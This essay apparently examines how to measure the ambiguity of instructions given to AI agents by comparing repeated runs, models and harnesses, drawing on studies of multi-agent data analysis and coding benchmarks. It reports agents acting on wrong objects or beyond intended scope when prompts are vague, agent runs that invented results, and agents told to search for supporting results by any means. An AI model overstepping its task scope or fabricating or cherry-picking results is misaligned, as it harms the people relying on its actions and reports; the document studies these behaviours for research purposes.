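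These correlations don't show that entropy measures error rather than ambiguity, because they are partly a result of arithmetic. If the tests are thorough and accept only one behavior, at most one group of programs can pass them all. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, at least 30% of the programs must fail, whether the smaller groups contain bugs or follow other permitted readings. A benchmark counts both as incorrect, so the filter requirement would add to the correlation even if none of its programs had a bug.

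Wei and colleagues avoid some of this by excluding open-ended tasks and assuming that each problem has one correct behavior. If that assumption is right, all the spread in their data is error. An operator who finds the same entropy for a loosely worded step can't assume that error caused it.

### Telling ambiguity from error

The best evidence comes from changing the wording while keeping the task and the model fixed, as Orchid does. Its results also show that generated programs can disagree for reasons other than wording. CodeLlama, the weakest model tested, solved only 6% of the checked BigCodeBench tasks with their original descriptions. Half of the program pairs it generated from those descriptions conflicted, and ambiguous wording didn't increase that rate.

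If the fault lies in the text, a rewrite based on one model's programs should help other models too. SpecFix's rewrites raised other models' accuracy by 9.6% on average, compared with about 34% for the model that made them, and accuracy fell in three of the twelve pairings. Some of the original confusion therefore came from the text, but much of the gain was specific to one model. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the model-specific gain came from correcting that model's errors, because models can also differ in their default readings.

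An operator with a single requirement has neither a matched clear version nor a set of tests. Group size does not reliably separate bugs from permitted readings, because wrong programs can form large groups and a rare permitted reading may appear in only one program. Wei and colleagues looked at problems where at least three of six programs were wrong. In 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B, five or six programs shared the same wrong behavior.

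It may help to measure how much the groups differ. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adds distances between groups to the calculation, much like the similarity-based diversity measures described earlier. In the filter example, the programs that keep the listed values and those that remove them differ on almost every input, while the tenth program differs from the majority only when a value repeats. A small distance often indicates a bug in an unusual case, but requirements often don't cover unusual cases, so it can also reflect a genuine choice.

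Asking a model directly whether a requirement is ambiguous works poorly. In Orchid, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the lexically ambiguous requirements, but only 51% of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. If clear and ambiguous requirements were equal in number, it must also have flagged about 94% of the clear ones.

The remaining step is to read one program from each group and check it against the wording. This is much less work than reading every program, and the outputs on which the groups differ show where to look. For the filter requirement, a reader would see that the text allows both keeping and removing, but gives no reason to drop repeats. The operator can confirm the result by adding each reading to the requirement in turn and checking whether new programs follow it, as in the clarification method of Hou and colleagues.

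### When the inputs miss the difference

This method depends on test inputs that expose differences in the programs' behavior. Adding inputs can split a group but never merge two, so the measured entropy of a fixed set of programs can only stay the same or rise. A low value may mean that the programs agree or that the inputs tested did not reveal their differences.

In Orchid's syntactic example, the difference between the two programs is easy to miss. One removes repeats and sorts the result, while the other sorts the list but then builds its answer from the original, unsorted list. Yang and colleagues give 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1 as an input that separates them, but in standard Python both programs return 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 because of how Python stores small whole numbers in a set. The input 8, 1 does separate them, since the first returns 1, 8 and the second returns 8, 1.

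A model that writes test inputs from an ambiguous description may overlook the same cases as the model that writes the programs, particularly if they are the same model. Richter and Papadakis avoided this problem in their main experiments by using the benchmarks' own test inputs. ClarifyGPT's small changes to test inputs add variety, but they can also produce inputs that the requirement excludes. For example, if a requirement covers only positive numbers, subtracting 1 from an input of 1 gives 0, which two programs may handle differently, and ClarifyGPT would then ask an unnecessary question.

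Symbolic execution represents inputs as unknowns and searches for values on which two programs differ, so in principle nobody has to choose the inputs. But no method can decide equivalence for all programs, so the search needs a time limit. Sharma and David counted two programs as equivalent if the search found no difference within ten seconds, which can hide real differences between complicated programs. Wei and colleagues also found that symbolic execution tried impossible inputs, such as negative array lengths. In their comparison, entropy based on symbolic execution generally predicted correctness much less well than entropy based on generated test inputs.

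For a plan step, the starting state serves as the input. If an agent can carry out a step with a script, the operator can have it write ten scripts and run each one on many small test directories, including one with a 45-day-old log to distinguish scripts with a 30-day cutoff from those with a 90-day cutoff. This takes less work than restoring a server for every run and exposes more differences between the scripts. But an agent working directly might look at the server before choosing a cutoff, so its scripts may not match what it would do itself.

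## Comparing different models and harnesses on the same instruction

Suppose one model almost always interprets "old" log files as files older than 30 days, and another almost always interprets them as files older than 90 days. Ten runs of either model would agree, so they wouldn't reveal that "old" is vague, but one run of each model would. Every executor has its own default interpretations, so comparing several executors can reveal choices that don't show up in repeated runs of one.

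### Disagreement among human readers

Software engineers used people in this way long before language models could carry out a plan. One reader is rarely enough because, as Berry (2007) points out in *Requirements Engineering*, a reader who understands one interpretation tends to think it is the only one. In *Exploring Requirements* (1989), Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg proposed an "ambiguity poll", in which several people read a requirement and independently answer a numerical question about it, such as what the product would cost. The further apart the highest and lowest answers are, the more ambiguous the requirement. For the log-file step, one could ask colleagues how many files the agent should archive. On a server with 100 logs older than 7 days, of which 20 are older than 90 days, the answers might range from 20 to 100.

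Francis Chantree and colleagues later called an ambiguity nocuous if readers interpret it differently, and innocuous if they settle on the same interpretation even though the grammar allows others. An ambiguity that is innocuous among administrators at one company may become nocuous when a contractor reads the same plan.

Researchers have run similar experiments with data analysis. In one, 29 teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. A larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts test it again on the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same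 result within a set tolerance.

### Four models and five personas

Bertran and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. They used three datasets: the football data, a randomized trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take, and decades of American election surveys. On the surveys, the agents tested whether people who watch more TV news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. Each agent received the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but decided how to clean the data, which variables to control for and which statistical method to use. The four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) worked in the same harness.

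An AI auditor read the transcript of every run and rejected those that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or used unsuitable methods. The 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%) that passed still reached different conclusions. On the election surveys, some estimated a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as how many control variables to include and whether to combine survey years.

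Each agent also had one of five personas. The neutral persona only asked for a rigorous analysis. The skeptical persona added that the hypothesis was probably false, and the enthusiastic one added that it was true. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme of them added that it didn't matter how. Between the skeptical persona and this most extreme one, the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming trial. The shares for the skeptical and enthusiastic personas, which didn't ask for a search, differed only modestly.

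Because a persona is part of the instruction, those 34 to 66 points don't measure the latitude of the hypothesis. An agent that has to find the strongest supporting evidence has a different job from one that has to test a claim. The equivalent for the log-file step would be telling one agent to be careful with data and another to free as much space as possible. The runs that passed the audit show that analyses the auditor judged sound can reach either conclusion. But the proportion that reached each one depends on how many agents the researchers gave each persona.

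The audit also changes the mix of models and personas in the sample. It rejected 18% of Claude Sonnet's runs and 48% of Qwen3 Coder's, and the rate ranged from 3% for Sonnet with the enthusiastic persona to 84% for Qwen3 Coder with the most extreme persona. An operator who runs every combination equally often and keeps only the runs that pass will therefore have more runs from Sonnet than from Qwen3 Coder. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may also have been more likely to accept choices that Sonnet tends to make.

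Executors can respond very differently to the same change in a prompt. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the question of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When they asked the agents to select the results that best fit the hypothesis, the number of runs that declared it supported rose from 2 to 18 for Claude Code, but only from 3 to 5 for Codex. Neither agent's estimates changed much, so an operator who compared only the estimates would have missed the effect on Claude Code.

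### The 150-agent pilot

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave every agent the same instructions, which makes their pilot study a better guide to latitude. It imitates a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers spent about 27 person-years testing six hypotheses on one dataset. The pilot used 150 Claude Code agents, 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Claude Opus 4.6, and cost $1,558. The agents received ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares, and tested whether six properties of the market had changed. For each property, an agent chose a measure, estimated its average yearly change and wrote up the result. The agents worked in isolated containers because agents in trial runs without isolation had copied one another's outputs.

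Gao and Xiao measure spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates. For each fork, they also calculate how much of the variance the agents' choice of option explains. The figure for the variance explained by the model comes from their earlier report on the same pilot, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026). All ranges are in percentage points per year.

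| Property | Interquartile range | Fork | Variance the fork explains | Range within each option | Variance the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 16% | 1.45–2.73 | 13.2% |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Log or level regression | 88% | 0.003–0.11 | 44.6% |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% | 1.26–3.26 | 2.1% |
| Volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 | 8.5% |
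| Volatility | 0.54 | Log or level regression | 21% | 0.005–0.12 | Not listed |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% | 1.35–2.59 | 6.5% |

The ranges for price impact leave out six agents that used a third measure.

The clearest case is the question "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found an increase of about 6.1% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decrease of about 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose over the period and each traded share was worth more dollars. Agents that chose the same unit agreed almost exactly, so nearly all the spread comes from the two readings of "volume".

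No single choice of method explains the spread in the market efficiency results. In an efficient market, prices follow a random walk, so past changes don't help predict future ones. Some agents tested this directly with autocorrelation, which compares successive price changes. Others used the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals, because the variance of a random walk grows in proportion to time. The range was still 1.45 among the agents that used variance ratios and 2.73 among those that used autocorrelation, which is more than the range of the whole group.

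Most of the remaining variation comes from choices within each measure. Some agents used the absolute value of the autocorrelation, because a negative autocorrelation makes prices as predictable as a positive one of the same size, while others kept the sign. The median estimate was a rise of 1.6% a year with absolute values and a fall of 0.6% with signed ones. Agents also calculated price changes over either one minute or five. The ranges fall to between 0.02 and 0.34 only when the agents that used autocorrelation are grouped by both choices.

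The question defined the quoted spread (the gap between the best prices at which one can buy and sell), and every agent found that it fell by roughly 6% a year. The agents differed in whether they estimated percentage growth directly or calculated an average yearly change, which the researchers then converted into a percentage. This fork explains 88% of the variance, but the total variance was small, so an operator would probably count all these runs as the same execution.

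The statistics can also mislead. For volatility, the fork explains only 21% of the variance, yet fixing it cuts the interquartile range by more than three quarters. This can happen when a few extreme estimates make up most of the variance, because the interquartile range leaves them out. It also leaves out any group smaller than a quarter of the sample, even if that group chose a different reading.

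### What one model would have missed

Sonnet and Opus often preferred different methods. For market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose autocorrelation measures, while all 50 Opus agents chose variance ratios. Ten Sonnet runs would include no variance ratios about a quarter of the time ($0.87^{10} \approx 0.25$), and ten Opus runs would probably include no autocorrelation measures. Five runs of each model would almost certainly include both methods.

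Half of the Sonnet agents measured volume in dollars, compared with 80% of the Opus agents. The interquartile range for Opus alone would probably have been less than one point, because the 20% that counted shares would have fallen outside the middle half. A study of only Opus agents might therefore have reported near-agreement even though a fifth of its runs produced results with the opposite sign.

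Gao and Xiao later gave the same tasks to 35 Codex agents, using two OpenAI models. This time 34 of the agents measured volume in shares, and the range for volume fell from 10.69 to 1.7. The other agent used dollars and found an increase of 5.8%, close to the result from the Claude agents. An operator who had run only Codex would have had little reason to suspect that "volume" was ambiguous.

This result undermines a suggestion in Gao and Xiao's earlier report, which proposes running AI agents before a human study begins. They argue that if the agents disagree, the research question probably needs more detail, and that if the agents agree, researchers can be more confident that human analysts will too. Disagreement over dollars and shares was useful evidence that the question was unclear. But the Codex agents' agreement on shares would have given researchers false confidence, since most of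 the Claude agents chose dollars.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, recommend using models from at least two providers. They had six models from three providers analyze how often the government of New Brunswick, Canada, reappoints people to public positions, with 480 attempts in total. The estimates fell into clusters, largely because of unspecified details of data preparation, such as how to sort records, treat missing values and decide which records to include. Their advice is sensible, but the provider is only a rough guide to how much two models differ. Sonnet and Opus chose different measures even though they come from the same company. By contrast, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, report that four OpenAI models made broadly similar choices when they repeated the 164 finance teams' analysis.

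An agent with a strong default may still know about the alternative. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration study, Claude Code's main analysis included both the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving each year, while Codex's used only one of these at a time. Each agent planned to use the other's approach as an additional check. Reading the agents' plans and secondary analyses can therefore reveal some alternatives without running another executor.

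### Spread within and between executors

To find out whether more runs or more executors would be useful, the operator can split the entropy into a part within executors and a part between them, just as earlier sections split it by starting state and by clarification. For the choices of the 150 Claude agents, this gives:

| Choice | Total | Within models | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 0.98 bits | 0.37 | 0.61 |
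| Dollars or shares | 0.97 bits | 0.91 | 0.06 |

The totals are almost equal, but the next steps differ. Running either Claude model more times would reveal the choice between dollars and shares, while the choice of efficiency measure is much easier to detect by running both models.

The totals also depend on which agents are in the sample. On the same question, the entropy of the choice of efficiency measure is 0 bits for Opus alone, 0.56 for Sonnet alone and 0.98 for the pilot's two-to-one mixture. For volume, the entropy is 0.97 bits with the Claude agents and 0.19 with the Codex agents.

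When the results are numbers, the same split works with variance. Let $w_m$ be the share of runs from executor $m$, $\mu_m$ the mean of its results, $\sigma_m^2$ their variance, and $\mu$ the mean of all runs. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sum_m w_m \sigma_m^2 + \sum_m w_m (\mu_m - \mu)^2$$

Volume is a simple example if we assume that every agent measuring it in dollars gets an estimate of 6.1 and every agent measuring it in shares gets −4.6, a difference of 10.7 points. Sonnet uses dollars in 50% of its runs and Opus in 80%, so the two models' means differ by $0.3 \times 10.7 = 3.21$. Two thirds of the agents use Sonnet, so the variance between models is $\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} \times 3.21^2 \approx 2.3$. The total variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 10.7^2 \approx 27.5$. The model therefore explains about 8% of the variance, close to the 8.5% that Gao and Xiao calculated from the actual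 estimates.

Gao and Xiao conclude in their later paper that much of the dispersion comes from differences between models. That is true of the choice of efficiency measure, but less so of the estimates. In the five cases where they report a figure, the model explains 45% of the variance for the quoted spread and between 2% and 14% for the others. The figure for market efficiency is only 13%, even though the models chose such different measures. Agents that use the same measure can still get very different results, depending on whether they keep the sign.

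Some variance will appear between executors even if they all behave alike, because each has only a few runs. With $m$ identical executors and $N$ runs in total, the expected share is

$$\frac{m-1}{N-1}$$

With two models and 150 runs, this is less than 1%, but with five executors and four runs each, it is $4/19$, or 21%. The shuffling check described earlier shows how large the share can get by chance.

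Differences between executors can also be smaller than the differences within one executor. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the statistical models that their agents fitted, dividing the number of design decisions two models shared by the number that either included. The median similarity was 0.70 between two models from Codex, 0.45 between two from Claude Code, and 0.55 between one from each. Part of the reason is that Claude Code fitted about 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex, and many of them were deliberate variations to check the main result. An operator comparing executors should therefore compare whole runs, or only each run's main analysis.

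For measuring latitude, it is more useful to count the kinds of execution that the wording permits and at least one executor produced. This count doesn't depend on how many runs each executor had, except that rare kinds need more runs to appear. Adding an executor can raise the count but not lower it. But new executors also make new mistakes. In Cui and Alexander's experiment, Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it received the whole task at once, but failed every time when it received the task in five parts, because it got a file path wrong. This large difference from the other models is unrelated to what the instruction allows.

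### Separating the model from the harness

The comparison between Claude Code and Codex changes the model and the harness together, so it can't show which caused a difference. To separate them, the operator has to run each model in each harness, as AM-Bench does with five models and four harnesses. If one model uses a 30-day cutoff for old logs in every harness and another uses 90 days in every harness, the cutoff depends on the model. If the cutoff changes when the same model moves to another harness, the harness's prompt, tools or supplied context probably affects how the agent interprets "old".

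A harness can also determine how much the agent knows when it makes a choice. Huang, Menkveld and Yu couldn't give their confidential trading data to an outside model, so GPT-5.2 wrote the analysis code from a description of the data and they ran it on their own computers. Gao and Xiao's agents could look at the data first and change their approach. For example, an agent that has to write an archiving script without seeing the server can't notice that the newest log is two years old or that the disk is almost full.

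An operator who only wants to know whether the step permits a certain execution doesn't need to know whether the model or the harness led to it, unless the harness adds its own rules. For example, if a harness's instructions forbid deleting files, its runs will always keep the original logs, so they can't show whether "archive" also allows an agent to delete them. The operator should read each harness's standing instructions before treating the step as the same instruction in every harness.

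### Peer review and exemplars

Executors are useful as separate readers only if they can't see each other's work. After the independent analyses, Gao and Xiao's agents revised their reports twice, first after receiving written comments from two AI reviewers, one using Sonnet and one Opus, and then after receiving the five highest-rated reports. The table gives the interquartile range of the estimates after each stage, in percentage points per year.

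| Property | Independent work | After peer review | After seeing top reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

Peer review barely affected the spread, although 42% of the agents changed at least one measure. The reviewers raised different points with different agents, so the agents moved in different directions.

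The top reports had a much larger effect because every agent saw the same five. For price impact, four of the five used the same measure, and the share of agents using it rose from 56% to 99%. For volume, two reports used dollars, two used shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 agents kept their original measure, but the range didn't change. For market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation switched to variance ratios, but some kept the sign and others didn't, which more than doubled the range.

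Gao and Xiao call this imitation because the agents seemed to copy the reports without checking whether the new measure was better. The questions, and therefore their latitude, stayed the same throughout, but the spread fell by 80% in one case and more than doubled in another. Operators may see the same effect if agents can discuss a step before carrying it out, or if later runs can read the results of earlier ones.

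### Finding the word behind a fork

A fork is more useful to the plan's author once somebody knows which words cause it. The operator can start by listing what the groups of runs did differently and then find the words in the step that led to each difference. *The art and science of disambiguation* (2006) describes a technique that can help, Gause and Weinberg's "Mary had a little lamb", which involves breaking a statement into its parts and considering what each could mean. "Had", for example, could mean that Mary owned the lamb or that she ate it. In the log-file step, the cutoffs of 7, 30 and 90 days are interpretations of "old", while compressing, moving and copying the files are interpretations of "archive".

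This match is only a guess until the operator tests it by running every executor on versions of the step that each clarify the suspected word differently and change nothing else. If "old" caused the fork, each executor should follow the cutoff it is given, but the executors should still differ over compressing, moving and copying. For the pilot's volume question, the test would replace "daily trading volume" with "the number of shares traded each day" in one version and "the dollar value of shares traded each day" in another. Gao and Xiao didn't run such a test, but compared questions that defined their terms with questions that didn't, and these also differ in subject.

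One phrase can cause several forks, and some appear only after the operator settles another. Replacing "market efficiency" with "the autocorrelation of returns" would settle the choice of measure but leave open whether to keep the sign and which interval to use. So the operator has to repeat the test after each change until the remaining differences no longer matter.

The words that make runs diverge may also be outside the step. Nothing in the wording of the quoted-spread question suggests either a log or a level regression, but the general instructions called for "the average per-year change in percentage points", which one can calculate either way. With a plan, the operator should also check the introduction, the earlier steps and the harness's standing instructions. If nothing there explains the divergence, the plan has left out a detail, and the author has to add it rather than reword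 what is there.

Bertran and colleagues tried something similar with a whole instruction. They gave their agents the written method of one of the 29 football teams and let them depart from it where they thought necessary. The agents still had to fill in details that the team hadn't recorded, but the agents' estimates clustered around the team's, and none of the unrecorded choices changed the conclusion.

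## When runs agree although the wording allows more

Suppose all ten runs of the log-file step compress everything older than 30 days and delete the originals. Either the wording permits nothing else, or the agent has a default reading and follows it every time. The entropy is 0 bits in both cases, however many runs there are, so spread cannot distinguish them. This is the most serious objection to using spread as a measure of latitude. In AM-Bench, for example, the runs with a missing constraint all failed in the same way although the request permitted more.

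How much an operator can learn from agreement depends on how common such defaults are. Call a step narrow if it permits one execution and wide if it permits several. Suppose that ten runs of a narrow step always match, and that ten runs of a wide step match with probability $a$. After ten matching runs,

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{wide})} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{1}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the probability that ten runs all match on a step that isn't narrow. If half of a plan's steps are narrow, ten matching runs raise the probability that a given step is narrow from 50% to 91% when $a$ is 0.1, but only to 59% when $a$ is 0.7.

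### Confident answers to ambiguous questions

Some evidence about defaults comes from question answering. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single correct answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", accepts any of several answers. The third, ambiguous question is the single-answer question with a necessary detail removed. For example, a question about which club first won the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup became one about "all three of those tournaments".

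Researchers tested five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4.1) with 16 ways of scoring uncertainty, several of which compare repeated answers. Uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the models answered wrongly. The researchers attribute this to a model committing to one interpretation and then answering consistently.

The table shows how well three of the scores pick out bad answers, averaged over the five models. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no better than chance. For an ambiguous question, only a request for clarification counts as a good answer.

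| Uncertainty score | Single-answer questions | Questions with several valid answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different meanings in repeated answers | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

All 16 scores did worse on both of the harder sets, but for opposite reasons. A model that knows $N$ valid answers and picks among them evenly gives each a probability of $1/N$, so it seems uncertain although every answer is right. With ambiguous questions, it often seems too certain. Repeated runs of "Pick any three log files to test the compression" might therefore vary widely, while runs of "Archive the old log files" might all agree, because only the first instruction tells the agent that it has a choice.

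The study probably exaggerates how rarely models notice ambiguity. Three of the five never asked for clarification and the other two asked in 0.7% and 3.5% of cases, but the prompt told them to provide only a short answer. Uncertainty scores for ambiguous questions can also be higher than those for right answers even when they are lower than those for wrong ones, so ambiguity may leave some trace. And a model can be consistent by giving an answer general enough to fit several readings, but an agent that has to choose files can't. Still, an uncertainty cutoff that catches most wrong answers would miss many ambiguous questions. Goloburda and colleagues also cite *The Illusion of Certainty*, which found that uncertainty scores can become nearly random when a question has more than one answer.

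### Agents that guess the target

Agents that can change files and servers also tend to pick an interpretation and proceed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tests this with a benchmark called UnderSpecBench. Its 69 task families include deleting stale branches from a code repository and rolling back a release. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, but the prompts vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system (two levels). That gives 32 prompts per family and 2,208 in total.

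The prompts were tested in five configurations: Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek v4 in the OpenCode harness, Haiku in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. An automatic check compared the state before and after each run. The table covers only runs in which the agent acted, and a run can count in both of the last two rows.

| | Fully named target | Least certain target |
|---|---|---|
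| Did the intended action and nothing else | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Exceeded the intended scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Depending on the configuration, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs that acted hit a wrong object or exceeded the scope. These were 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Much of the fall to 8.6% follows from the design. The vaguest prompts use phrases like "the old one", which fit several objects, but the check accepts only one of them, so the wording permits some of the "wrong" objects. The design didn't force the agents to proceed, yet they acted in 59.5% of runs with the least certain target, compared with 70.9% with a fully named one. Whether a mistake would affect a shared system made almost no difference to how often they acted (64.0% compared with 65.5%).

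These results show that agents guess, but not whether an agent guesses the same way each time, because the study doesn't report repeated runs of the same prompt. Suppose a repository has three old branches and the writer could equally well have meant any of them. One agent picks a branch to delete at random, so its runs have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Another always deletes the branch with the oldest last change, so its entropy is 0. Over many such tasks, both would delete the intended branch about a third of the time.

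Clarifying questions are a second sign of latitude, and they can reveal it even when the other runs match. If nine runs delete the same branch and one stops to ask which branch the operator means, that question is better evidence of the step's latitude than the nine matching results. How often agents ask depends heavily on the executor. In OpenCode, Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode and 31.8% in Codex, possibly because Codex makes asking easier.

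Agents asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but not consistently more often as the intended action became vaguer. For Haiku in Claude Code, the rates across the four levels of vagueness were 30%, 34%, 63% and 50%. An agent that sees three candidate branches can easily ask which one is meant, but a vague verb like "tidy up" doesn't suggest such an obvious question.

### Twenty matching runs of a misread instruction

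Runs can also agree on a reading that the text rules out. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) propose a standard for describing simulations that use language models, and they tested whether it was needed by rebuilding a published simulation. In it, 24 agents repeatedly meet in pairs, and each chooses the letter M or Q. A match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, so the population gradually settles on one letter.

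The original paper has the model answer as an outside observer who predicts a player's choice. When Downes and colleagues followed this instruction, M won in 7 of 20 runs. They also built the version that someone who overlooked the instruction might build, in which the model answers as the player. In that version, M won all 20 runs, and the agents converged in about 5 rounds instead of 16.

If we group the runs by the winning letter, the correct version has an entropy of 0.93 bits and the misread one has 0. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of a clear instruction would trust the wrong version. The twenty runs couldn't reveal the misreading because whoever builds the simulation interprets the instruction once, and every run uses that interpretation. The same would happen if an agent wrote a single archiving script with a 30-day cutoff and the operator ran it twenty times. Repeated runs can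 show how an instruction affects behavior only if each run starts before the executor interprets it.

The rebuilt simulation used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the original.

### Whether more models help

A second model can reveal a fork that the first one hides, as when nearly all the Codex agents measured volume in shares but the Claude agents were split between shares and dollars. This works only if the models have different defaults. Let $c$ be the probability that all available models share one default for a given wide step. Otherwise, suppose that each of $m$ models independently follows the most common reading with probability $r$. The probability that they all agree on that reading is then

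$$c + (1-c)\,r^m$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$, five models agree about 32% of the time. Adding more models can't bring this below 30%.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that models give similar responses to open-ended requests. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests and compared them using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity. Most responses to their best-known example, "Write a metaphor about time", compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

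Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, which makes them similar even if their ideas differ. Pairs with clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and style don't account for all of the convergence. Neither study has a human baseline, and people may converge too, as they have compared time to a river since antiquity.

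Counting ideas is more useful for measuring latitude than a similarity score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, collected 750 responses, and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Several metaphors were offered in 132 responses, most of which came from five models. Of the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river. If we drew ten of those 617 at random, all ten would use the river about one time in five ($0.851^{10} \approx 0.20$), although the request permits any metaphor.

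Of the 37 comparisons the labels covered, 26 appeared only in the menus. Asking for several answers can thus bring out options that don't appear when each run gives only one.

Asking for something unusual worked less well. In a test on twelve topics, one prompt told models to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then choose a different approach. Among responses with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

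Studies of wrong answers also suggest that different models share defaults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies, so newer models may not have different defaults. This is only an analogy, because a wrong answer to a clear question is different from a permitted reading of a vague plan step.

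*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. An operator looking for latitude doesn't need a majority, since one run is enough to show that an execution is possible. It makes sense to check every unusual execution against the wording instead of dismissing it as noise. Using more models can help find such executions, but not when all the models share a default.

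### Listing the readings first

Instead of sampling, one can ask for possible readings, discard those that don't fit the wording, and have an agent carry out the rest. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, 150 agents mostly rediscovered the same forks, and all missed an approach that 58% of the human teams had used. Gao and Xiao then switched to a similar method and applied it to ten published studies, each with its data and code.

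One agent first reproduces the published result. A second lists every choice in the analysis and the options for each, and must tie every option to a specific variable or file. It found between 138 and 266 options per study. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone has seen an estimate, then selects the four to eight choices that seem to matter most. A script runs the combinations of the valid options for those choices, along with some questionable options as extra, flagged cases. Another agent reviews the code. The median cost was $56 per study.

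This method can test options that no agent would have chosen unprompted. In one study, all 216 combinations gave an effect in the same direction as the published result. The effect was statistically significant in 58% of the distinct analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition. Runs in which the agent always kept the published definition would not have revealed this difference.

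Gao and Xiao's screen asks whether an option is sound and relevant as statistics. For a plan step, the question is whether a reading fits the words. A screen of the log-file step might look like this:

| Candidate reading | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compress logs older than 90 days and keep the originals | Valid | Nothing in the step sets a cutoff or mentions the originals |
| Collect old logs from other machines onto the staging server | Questionable | The grammar allows it, but few readers would expect it |
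| Delete the old logs without keeping a copy | Invalid | Deleting is not archiving |

The operator then adds each surviving reading to the step and runs each version from the same saved state. This resembles running clarified versions of a step, but starts with a deliberate search for readings that the agent doesn't choose by itself. The runs are still necessary because a choice that the wording leaves open may not matter in practice. Downes and colleagues varied six choices in the naming-game simulation, and the description left one of them open, which was what to do when the program can't interpret a model's answer. M won 7 of 20 runs under each option because such failures occurred in fewer than 1% of calls.

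### Charting forks from finished runs

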